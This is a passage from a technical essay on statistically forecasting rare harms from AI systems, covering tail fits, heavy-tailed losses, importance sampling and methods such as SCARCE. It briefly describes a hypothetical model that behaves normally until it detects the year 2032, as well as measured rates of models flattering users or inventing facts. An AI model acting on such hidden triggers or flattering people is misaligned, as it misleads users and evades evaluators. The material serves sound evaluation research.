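If the scores defined by Jones and colleagues are normally distributed with mean −2.5 and standard deviation 0.4, one query in 100,000 has a harm rate above 11%. If every score below −2.5 then moves 50% further from −2.5, the safer half of the queries become safer and the riskier half don't change, so the true figure is still 11%. But the mean is now −2.58 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the forecast from a normal fit nearly doubles to 21%, even though the only change was to make some queries safer.

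The error can be far larger in the other direction if the rare event has a different cause from the ordinary variation in scores. Suppose ordinary scores have mean −3 and standard deviation 0.4, but one query in 10,000 uses a format that a safeguard doesn't recognise and has a harm rate of 0.5. These queries raise the overall standard deviation only from 0.400 to 0.401. A normal fit then gives a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of a harm rate of 0.5 or more, but the true chance is 10⁻⁴.

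The Gumbel-tail method would usually miss these queries too, because most evaluation sets of 1,000 queries would contain none. A larger random sample would eventually include some, but sampling more inputs doesn't reveal every hidden cause. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test input suggests that date, every score comes from the model's normal behaviour, and no curve fitted to those scores can predict what it will do in 2032.

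## When harms differ in size

The total damage a system causes depends on the number of harms and the size of each. The mean and variance of the total are easy to calculate. The tail of its distribution depends on how common the largest harms are, and AI developers have little data on those.

### The mean and variance of a total

Suppose the number of harms in a year is Poisson with mean λ, and each harm has a random size Z that is independent of the others and of the count. The total harm in a year then has the compound Poisson distribution from the section on clustered harms, with the size of a harm in place of the size of a cluster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this model for the losses from AI catastrophes.

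To find the variance of the total, sort the harms by size. If a share q of harms have size z, their number is itself Poisson with mean λq, and it is independent of the number of harms of any other size. These harms add λqz to the mean of the total. They add λqz² to its variance, because multiplying a count by z multiplies its variance by z². Adding up all the sizes gives

mean = λ × (average of Z)

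variance = λ × (average of Z²).

(One variance formula in *Dark Speculation* omits the square on the average size, but later ones include it.)

The first section described two systems. Every harm from the first costs $1,000, while harms from the second cost $1 except for one in 1,000 that costs $999,001. If each system causes 1,000 harms a year on average, both have a mean annual loss of $1 million. The standard deviation is about $32,000 for the first system and $999,000 for the second. The chance of losing more than $2 million in a year is practically zero for the first and 8% for the second.

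If harms cluster, the variance of the total harm is the average number of harms times the variance of Z, the size of a harm, plus the variance of the number of harms times the square of the average size.

### Fitting a curve to the total

Actuaries often approximate the distribution of a total with a standard curve that has the same mean and variance. A normal curve is reasonable when the total combines many harms and none dominates. Gamma and lognormal curves are common alternatives for totals that are never negative and have a long right tail. The gamma fit has shape mean²/variance and scale variance/mean. The formulas for the lognormal are in the earlier section on risk scores.

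Suppose a company's annual losses have a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million. The last column of the table is the limit from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution.

| Annual loss above | Normal | Gamma | Lognormal | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 10% |
| $50 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.0087% | 0.042% | 0.37% |
| $200 million | below 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

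The normal curve is unsuitable here because it gives a 37% chance of a negative loss. The gamma and lognormal curves are harder to choose between. The gamma gives twice the lognormal's probability at $10 million, but at $200 million the lognormal's probability is almost seven million times higher. Data on ordinary years could therefore favour either curve without establishing the probability of a very large loss.

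We can check the fitted curves' accuracy by calculating the tail for totals that really are compound Poisson. All five cases below have an annual mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million.

| Sizes of harms | How often they occur | Annual loss above $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always $9 million | Once in 9 years | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Gamma, averaging $1 million | Once a year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
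| Lognormal, averaging $1 million | Once a year | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pareto, averaging $1 million | Once a year | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Many tiny harms and a rare one of $199 million | The large one once in 4,400 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the sizes of individual harms are lognormally distributed, a lognormal fit to the total overstates the chance of losing $200 million by about a third, while a gamma fit understates it by a factor of five million. If the sizes are gamma distributed, the gamma fit is nine times too high and the lognormal fit is nearly 60 million times too high, so neither fit is reliable in general. The last case almost reaches the Cantelli limit, so assuming that harms occur independently doesn't by itself lower that limit.

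When harm sizes follow a lognormal or Pareto distribution, nearly every total above $200 million comes from a single large harm. The chance of such a total is therefore close to λ times the chance that a single harm exceeds $200 million. The two distributions happen to give the same probability at $200 million, but at $2 billion the Pareto probability is about 23 times higher.

Published work on insurance also warns against light tails. *Modeling Loss Severity*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, calls a Poisson count with gamma sizes a common choice, but adds that the gamma's light tail may make the likelihood of severe losses unrealistic. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Ballotta found that a life insurer's modeled probability of ruin was higher when the model allowed sudden jumps in value as well as smooth fluctuations. The jumps were normally distributed, so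 even light-tailed jumps raised the probability of ruin.

### Choosing the least informative shape

One proposal for avoiding an arbitrary choice is to use the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond the known mean and variance. The usual measure of how little a distribution assumes is its *entropy*, the average of −ln f(Z), where f is the probability density. Entropy is high when probability is spread widely and low when it is concentrated on a few values. The principle of *maximum entropy* selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known facts.

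The maximum-entropy distribution is normal for a quantity that can take any real value when only its mean and variance are known. If the quantity can't be negative and only its mean is known, the maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, and its standard deviation equals its mean.

The difficulty comes when we know both the mean and the variance of a non-negative quantity. Any maximizing density must then have the form

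f(x) = exp(−a − bx − cx²).

If c is positive, the density is a normal curve cut off at zero, and its standard deviation is always below its mean. If c is zero, it is exponential. If c is negative, the density eventually rises without limit, so the total probability would be infinite. Dowson and Wragg proved in 1973 that no maximizing distribution exists when the standard deviation exceeds the mean.

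Harm sizes often fall in this category. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) models losses from natural catastrophes with a lognormal distribution that an earlier study calibrated to data. The distribution's mean is about $160 million per event, and its parameters imply a standard deviation 1.3 times as large.

Suppose we search for the maximum-entropy distribution anyway, using the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 3 (in millions of dollars). An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a variance of 1, so we need another 8 to reach 9. We can get this by adding a rare harm of size L with a probability of about 8/L². As L grows, the entropy approaches that of the exponential, which is the upper limit, but never reaches it. The chance of exceeding $200 million is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ when L is $1 billion and 8 × 10⁻¹² when L is $1 trillion. In the limit, the probability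 of the rare harm falls to zero, and the chance of exceeding $200 million is that of the exponential, about 10⁻⁸⁷. The search for the least informative distribution therefore leads to one without the large variance that made the company worry about its tail.

The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. If we know the mean and variance of the logarithm of the loss, maximizing entropy on that scale gives a lognormal distribution for the loss. It would be odd to call this choice neutral, because another scale could have given a different tail.

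### When the variance is infinite

Some distributions have no finite variance to estimate, as may be true of superspreading events. In the Pareto distribution, the chance that a harm exceeds size x is

(θ/(x + θ))^α,

where θ sets the scale and a smaller α means a heavier tail. As *Modeling Loss Severity* explains, the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2.

If α is 2 or less, the variance of a sample describes only the harms that have happened so far. With α = 1.1, a sample with ten times as many harms typically has more than six times the variance.

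A moment fit can't detect this problem. If r is the variance divided by the square of the mean, the matching Pareto distribution has α = 2r/(r − 1), which is above 2 for every r above 1. (If r is 1 or less, no Pareto distribution matches.) An evaluator who fits a Pareto distribution this way will always conclude that the variance is finite, because the method assumes it.

The sample mean is unreliable too. If α is 1.1, a single harm is below the true mean 93% of the time, because a few enormous values raise the mean. Averaging many harms hardly helps. For α between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample mean falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the sample grows, which is 91% when α is 1.1 and 67% when α is 1.5.

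The shortfall can be large. In half of all samples of 1,000 harms with α = 1.1, no harm exceeds $74 million. The average harm in those samples is about $430,000, less than half the true mean. Most evaluators would therefore underestimate the mean, and a few would greatly overestimate it because their sample included a disaster.

### The same moments with a different tail

Measuring more moments eventually determines the distribution of a harm rate, as an earlier section explained. This is not always true of a loss, even if all its moments are finite. Heyde proved in 1963 that other distributions have exactly the same mean, variance and higher moments as the lognormal distribution.

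To construct one, let m and s² be the mean and variance of the logarithm of the loss, and multiply the lognormal density by

1 + sin(2π(ln x − m)/s²).

The sine adds probability at some sizes and removes it at others. To calculate the n-th moment, we weight the density by xⁿ, which moves the centre of the normal curve by ns² on a logarithmic scale. The sine repeats every s², so it has the same values around the new centre as around the old one. Its positive and negative parts therefore still cancel, and every moment is unchanged.

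In the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, s² is ln 10, so the pattern repeats each time the loss grows tenfold. The chance of exceeding $200 million is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the lognormal and 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the altered version. Subtracting the sine instead of adding it gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who knew every moment exactly would still be uncertain by a factor of at least two. Knowing only two moments leaves much more uncertainty, but adding moments doesn't always remove all of it.

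### Where AI risk models get their severities

The models of natural catastrophes above can use records of past losses. AI providers can also easily measure some operating costs, such as the cost of serving a request to a language model, which they can add up from the tokens processed and the tools called. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) proposes gamma or lognormal distributions for this cost per request. No similar measurement exists for the harm that a request might cause.

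Several recent models of AI harm therefore assume the severities. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices insurance for AI agents by multiplying a probability of failure by a mean severity. The probability comes from an assumed beta distribution for each type of task. The paper uses the resulting expected loss as the ground truth for measuring pricing errors, so a price with a small error matches the assumptions but may not cover real claims. The expected loss also doesn't show how likely very large losses are.

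*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise includes severity in a schematic premium formula, along with probability, exposure and an allowance for accumulated risk. It suggests that red teaming can help identify the upper bounds of severity. But a red team that causes a $5 million loss has shown only that the worst case is at least $5 million. Finding an upper bound requires knowing what prevents larger losses.

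A second approach borrows a distribution from a comparable process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces its existing picking system with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts from the known distribution of picking times for ordinary automation. To represent rare failures of the AI, the model has a small probability of replacing the usual time with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. The ordinary part of the model can be based on data, but the probability and heaviness of the added tail, which determine the chance of a disaster, come from expert judgement until the AI system's own failures supply some data.

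Perrier simulated a hypothetical supply chain with three stages: forecasting, picking and delivery. In the first version, using AI at every stage cut the chance of a total above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In the second version, which modelled the stages as moving between normal operation and failure, AI raised both the chance of a total above 100, from 4% to 11%, and the average of the worst 5%, from 130 to 211. The numbers are illustrative, so the difference between the versions reflects the choice of model more than the effects of AI.

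Adding a heavy-tailed distribution doesn't guarantee large failures either. In Perrier's forecasting stage, the AI's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so their average size is about 8. The errors meant to be extreme follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.7. This distribution has a heavier tail in the mathematical sense, but its typical error is smaller than the typical ordinary error.

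The third source is expert judgement. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among the levels. For financial losses, the "severe" level covers $100 million to $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level is "$100B-10T+", which leaves a gap between the two and no upper limit. If an expert gives the catastrophic level one point, that adds $1 billion to the expected loss if the harm is $100 billion, and $100 billion if it is $10 trillion. These answers can be used to rank risks, but not to calculate a mean or a variance.

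Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask for more detail. Their experts give a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For damage per attack, they fit a PERT distribution, a form of the beta stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6.

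A minimum near zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million give a mean of about $4 million and no chance of damage above $20 million. The maximum is whatever value makes the curve fit the expert's stated confidence, not a physical limit on damage.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when damage is fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. This is because their simulations vary the experts' estimates of averages, not the outcomes from one year to the next. Suppose every expert agrees that an attack costing $1 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected damage is then $10 million a year with no uncertainty, so the simulation would never produce a figure above $10 million, even though there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in a year. Its output is therefore a distribution of beliefs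 about expected damage and should not be read as the probability of a bad year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimates for attacks without AI are based partly on data, including historical rates and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. The estimates of how much AI adds are based on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied them for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other kinds of attack, a language model played five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

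In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. In some scenarios, the simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges, which reduced the mean. This helped produce the odd result that current AI lowered the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

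Carpenter and colleagues want to improve such judgements by making the scenarios more concrete. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. A US government programme already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in Atlanta.

The strongest argument for this approach is that past losses leave out catastrophes that haven't happened yet. If imagined catastrophes have a combined rate of 0.01 a year and an average cost of $500 million, they add $5 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who thinks of only a fifth of them would miss $4 million. But the result depends on the accuracy of the underwriters' estimates. Carpenter and colleagues first assume that errors in estimated costs average out to zero, which would not be true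 if all the underwriters shared the same blind spot. They later consider underwriters who are too anxious about extreme events.

Their model also assumes that the losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(sZ) for a loss Z and numbers s near zero. The usual definition requires this average to be finite, which excludes lognormal and Pareto losses because their average is infinite for every positive s. Carpenter and colleagues say that the wider framework can handle extreme losses, but their formulas for the mean and variance would not show how heavy the tail is.

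### Putting a cap on harm

An evaluator might object that no harm is unlimited, since a catastrophe can't kill more people than exist or destroy more wealth than there is. With any finite cap on harm, all the moments are finite and together determine the distribution, as they do for harm rates.

This solves the mathematical problem, but the practical one remains if the cap is very high. Take the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and an uncapped mean of $1 million, and count any loss above the cap as equal to it:

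| Cap on one harm | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.60 million | $9.4 million |
| $10 billion | $0.68 million | $27 million |
| $1 trillion | $0.80 million | $211 million |

The standard deviation depends mostly on where harm size is capped. Only about one harm in 50 million would reach $1 trillion, so no realistic sample could show whether $1 trillion was the right cap.

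A cap also makes a maximum-entropy distribution possible, but, oddly, raising the cap can lower the estimated chance of a large loss. In the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the maximum-entropy curve is close to an exponential with a small spike of probability just below the cap. The chance of exceeding $200 million is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a cap of $250 million, 8 × 10⁻⁶ with a cap of $1 billion, and 8 × 10⁻⁸ with a cap of $10 billion. It falls because when larger harms are allowed, a rarer harm is enough to account for the variance.

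A high cap doesn't improve the general limit either. Cantelli's worst case for a $200 million threshold includes no loss above $200 million, so the limit is the same whether the cap is $200 million or $1 trillion.

A low, enforced cap on each harm is much more useful. Suppose a payment system blocks any transfer above $50 million, and transfers are the only way the AI can cause a loss. If harms are independent and the total again has a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, exceeding $200 million takes at least five separate harms. Bennett's inequality, which limits the tail of a sum of bounded quantities, puts the chance of this below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the cap, the chance could be as high as 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

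That guarantee depends on the harms being independent, since a single fault could trigger many transfers of $50 million at once. The cap also has to apply to the harm itself. A $50 million limit on an insurance policy caps only what the insurer pays, and the victims or the company bear any loss above that.

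## Measurements that recover information about the tail

An evaluation that reports only a mean and a variance discards much of the information from its runs. Some of that information, such as the number of harms each prompt caused, can be kept without extra measurement. Other measurements require more runs or access to the model's internals. Which of these are worth making depends on the question, because a measurement that nearly determines the chance of harm in ten attempts can be of little use for estimating the chance in a thousand.

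### What a third moment adds

The obvious measurement to add to μ and σ is the average of p³, the chance that three runs of a randomly drawn prompt are all harmful. In the running example (μ = 0.001, σ = 0.01), given only the mean and variance, this chance could be anywhere from one in 98,000 (the concentrated population) to one in 10,000 (the diffuse one). Under the fitted beta distribution, it is one in 54,000.

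Suppose an evaluator knew that the third moment was one in 54,000 but didn't know the shape of the distribution. The table shows how much this would narrow the range of possible values for the chance of harm. Instead of the third moment, the last row uses the share of prompts that cause no harm in 100 runs, which is 97.7% for the same beta distribution.

| Known exactly | Harm in 10 attempts | Harm in 1,000 attempts |
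|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.65% to 0.91% | 0.99% to 59% |
| Mean, variance and average of p³ | 0.67% to 0.71% | 1.1% to 37% |
| Mean, variance and share with no harm in 100 runs | 0.66% to 0.79% | 2.3% to 15% |

The third moment is more useful than the share of harmless prompts for estimating the probability of harm in ten attempts, but less useful for 1,000 attempts. The third moment mostly reflects the riskiest prompts, because cubing a small harm rate makes it negligible, whereas the probability of harm in 1,000 attempts depends heavily on prompts with rates near 0.001.

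The third moment is also harder to estimate. Estimating it requires counting triples of harms instead of pairs, so a prompt with k harms in n runs contributes k(k − 1)(k − 2)/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)). In the earlier evaluation, where ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts produced ten harms, only the one prompt with three harms contributes anything, and the estimate would have been zero if that prompt had caused two.

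For the concentrated population, an evaluation of that size estimates the average of p³ with a standard error of 176% of its true value, compared with 80% for σ². Reducing the error to 10% would take about 310,000 prompts, nearly five times as many as σ² needs. Estimating the share of harmless prompts takes far fewer runs. With 100 runs on each of 1,000 prompts from the beta distribution, the evaluator would find that about 2.3% of prompts cause harm, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The same 100,000 runs would estimate the average of p³ with a standard error of about 130% of its true value.

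### Why moments determine the tail but not much else

The title of Lindsay and Basak's (2000) paper, *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, seems to contradict the earlier examples, in which distributions with the same mean and variance had very different tails. It refers to a limit on how far apart two distributions can be if they share their first few moments.

If two distributions share a mean and variance, their probabilities of exceeding a threshold z standard deviations above the mean differ by at most 1/(1 + z²), which is Cantelli's limit. If they share their first 2m moments, the limit eventually falls in proportion to 1/z²ᵐ as z grows, so each extra pair of moments makes it shrink faster. If those moments match a normal distribution's, the largest possible difference at five standard deviations is 3.8 percentage points with two moments, 0.32 with four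 and 0.0023 with ten.

Moments are much less informative about the middle of the distribution. Two distributions can share the first 60 moments of a normal distribution and still differ by 22 percentage points in the probability of a value below the mean.

The limit is on the absolute difference, though, and estimating the probability of rare harms requires a small relative error. The normal probability of exceeding the mean by five standard deviations is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so a difference of 0.0023% is about 80 times that probability. The faster decline may also begin only at very high thresholds. In the example of annual losses with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, the chance of losing more than $200 million could be as high as 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. If the third moment is also known and equals that of the lognormal distribution, the highest possible chance falls only to 1.2 ×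 10⁻⁴, about eleven times the lognormal's own probability, and adding the fourth moment doesn't lower it further.

For repeated attempts, the prompts with harm rates close to zero matter most. Moments describe them poorly because these prompts are not in the upper tail.

### Cheap additions to a published result

The most useful addition is a count of how many prompts caused no harm, one harm, two harms and so on. For the evaluation with ten harms, the counts are 994, 3, 2 and 1. They contain all the information about the moments that ten runs per prompt can provide, and a reader can use them to estimate the chance of harm in up to ten attempts without assuming a distribution. For five attempts, the reader calculates, for each prompt, the chance that five of its ten runs, picked at random, include a harm, and then averages over all the prompts. The result is 0.40%, compared with 0.60% for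 ten attempts.

An evaluator who can publish only one extra number should consider the share of prompts with no observed harm, along with the number of runs per prompt. This share directly estimates the chance that a random prompt produces no harm in that many runs, and that chance can't increase with more runs. Feng and colleagues used this share as the starting point for their most accurate predictions for 1,000 runs.

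The highest observed harm rates help to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in deployment will be. The Gumbel-tail method needs only the ten highest. But these rates are partly due to luck. A prompt that produces harm in three of ten runs has an observed rate of 0.3, but its expected rate is only 0.16 under the beta distribution fitted to the running example. Running the top prompts again and reporting the new results corrects for this. A hundred extra runs on each of the top ten prompts would add 1,000 runs to an evaluation of 10,000.

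To estimate the chance that many harms occur together, an evaluator needs to group results by suspected common cause, such as the template a prompt came from, the model version or the date. This requires labels but no extra runs. Suppose a test produces ten harms, which form 45 pairs, and its prompts come equally from 20 templates. If the template makes no difference, about two pairs should share a template. If 20 pairs do, the template is a likely source of clusters. Grouping can't reveal a cause that affects the whole test equally, such as a fault in the only model version tested.

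### Importance sampling

Counting harms becomes expensive when a prompt's harm rate is far below one in 1,000. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by sampling from a modified model that causes harm more often and then correcting for the modification. For a single prompt, the steps are:

1. Make a version of the model in which harmful answers are more common.
2. Sample answers to the prompt from this version.
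3. Judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Harmless answers get a weight of zero.
5. Average the weights of all the answers.

A rare harm can be measured by sampling from a modified model that produces it more often. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, and harmless answers count as zero. The mean of these weights gives the original harm rate on average, as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Suppose the original rate is 0.0001 and the modified model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely. About 10% of its answers are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the average weight is 0.0001. With 500 samples,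 the standard error is 13% of the true rate. Getting the same precision from the original model would take more than 500,000 samples.

In practice, a modification makes some harmful answers much more common than others. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer equally often, and the modified model gives one kind on 10% of runs but the other on only one run in a million. An evaluator who takes 500 samples will almost always miss the second kind and estimate about half the true rate. If an answer of the second kind appears, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. Over many repeated evaluations the estimates average to the true rate, although no individual estimate is close to it.

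Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models and 313 harmful queries they had used to study repeated sampling. They made a more harmful version of each model by adjusting its internal calculations as it wrote, without retraining it. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven, so they tried many settings on 10% of the queries and chose the one that should give the least variable estimates.

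With 1,000 samples per query, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough for harm rates of about 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

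These tests don't establish how accurate the method is for much rarer harms. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't measure rates far below 10⁻⁴, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which those samples contained no harm. They estimate a harm rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4, but this could be far too low if the modified model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would.

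The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. It also relies on an automated judge, whose mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never causes harm will appear to have a harm rate of about 10⁻⁴. Each estimate applies to one prompt, so more precise estimates provide no information about kinds of prompts the test left out.

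### Reaching rarer events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tackle the problem of uneven weights directly. They show that the variance of an importance sampling estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r),

where N is the number of samples, r is the share of the modified model's outputs in which the event occurs, and D measures how unevenly the modification raises the probabilities of those outputs. In the example where every harmful answer became 1,000 times as likely, r is 0.1 and D is zero. When the modified model neglects half of the harmful answers, r is still 0.1 but D is about 25,000, and the standard error rises from 13% of the true rate to more than 20 times the true rate.

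The method retrains the model in small steps to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven. Because a very rare event almost never occurs at the start, training uses a smoother signal, such as the probability the model gives to a particular word at each step.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were that a chosen token appeared somewhere in a short output. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities accurately, even for events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the token at each step, whether or not it appeared.

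For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples from the modified model were enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Training the modified model uses another 38,400 outputs, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary sample. In total, the method used about 1/950 as much computation as ordinary sampling would.

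Training isn't worthwhile for more common events. In a test where three chosen words had to appear in order, the method took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling for an event with probability 2.6 × 10⁻³. It took slightly less than ordinary sampling at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and one thirty-fifth as much at about 10⁻⁶. These savings can't be compared directly with the 10 to 20 times reported by Angell and colleagues, because the computation ordinary sampling needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the event.

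A chosen token also provides an unusually good training signal. For a harm such as an AI agent deleting important data, evaluators would have to find a signal that rises for every important way the harm can happen. If the signal misses one, training may make that way even rarer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can look uniform when important outputs are missing from the sample, so an evaluator might get no warning.

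*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Each output gets a score for how close it is to failure. The method finds the score that 10% of outputs exceed, generates new outputs above that score, finds the score that 10% of those exceed, and continues until it reaches the threshold for failure. Five stages of 10% give a probability of 10⁻⁵. This takes about 100,000 samples, compared with about ten million for ordinary sampling. SCARCE derives the score from the internal representations of labelled failures and successes, whereas older versions of the method needed an expert to design it.

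If no stage overestimates its probability on average, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the event that the score defines. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ therefore implies a true probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee provides no upper limit on the true probability, which is what an evaluator usually needs.

Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that a small random disturbance would make a classifier misread an image of a handwritten digit. The true probability averaged 0.40%. The best versions of SCARCE were off by about 0.001 percentage points on average, while a standard cascade gave an estimate more than twice the true probability. However, they had picked those versions by comparing many scores with the true probabilities for 50 other images, which isn't possible when the true probabilities are unknown.

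Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a language model would give a harmful answer to a population of users, for several assumed shares of attackers between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The error averaged 2.6% across these shares, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Harmful answers were rare in this test mostly because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied those rates by the assumed share of attackers. When they switched to another type of attack, the error rose to about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new type.

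*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that physicists use to simulate rare events. The method makes repeated random changes to a model's outputs, favouring changes that raise a chosen score, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The paper reports that eight million generated outputs were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in 100 trillion. Eight million ordinary samples would have less than a one in ten million chance of including an example.

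Their experiments measured properties such as the readability of children's stories, and no independent estimate exists for the rarest of them. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their own set of events, whose probabilities were known. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more computation than Yang and colleagues' own method used. Since they were testing a competitor, a third-party comparison would be more convincing.

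### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

The methods above try to measure a model as it is. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that the Gumbel-tail method, which extends a straight line through the highest risk scores, predicts its worst failures more accurately. They start by dividing the error of the forecast for the highest score in deployment into three main parts:

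forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from fitting only a few high scores. Its distribution is the same for every model except in scale, and with the usual settings it makes the forecast too high on average. The curvature error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved tail. It makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The last part arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set happened to miss, and it always makes the forecast too low.

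Training can reduce the curvature and the effect of missing kinds, because both depend on the model. At each step, Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error. A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, and in one trial the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only the adjustments that should lower a risk score.

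They tested it in two main settings. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks. About 87% of random evaluation sets of 44 prompts would therefore contain none, while most deployment sets of 891 prompts would contain at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold for new passwords. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced it less than sixfold.

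In the second setting, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, and about one layout in 700 contains many traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training for better performance did. After a statistical correction to both, the new method reduced it 52-fold and ordinary training reduced it 26-fold.

The password result is less useful than it looks because both the new method and ordinary safety training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. A version of the new method designed to change the model as little as possible is more relevant to models that still carry some risk. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game.

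Schwarzer and Niekum also used real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Before training, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The gentler training, which they applied to one of these models, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

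Training requires risk scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment being simulated, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets. The training sets also have to include the rare inputs that small evaluation sets tend to miss, such as the strong attacks on the password. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new sets of the same kinds of inputs used in training, so a kind of input missing from both the training and the evaluation could still be much more dangerous than forecast.
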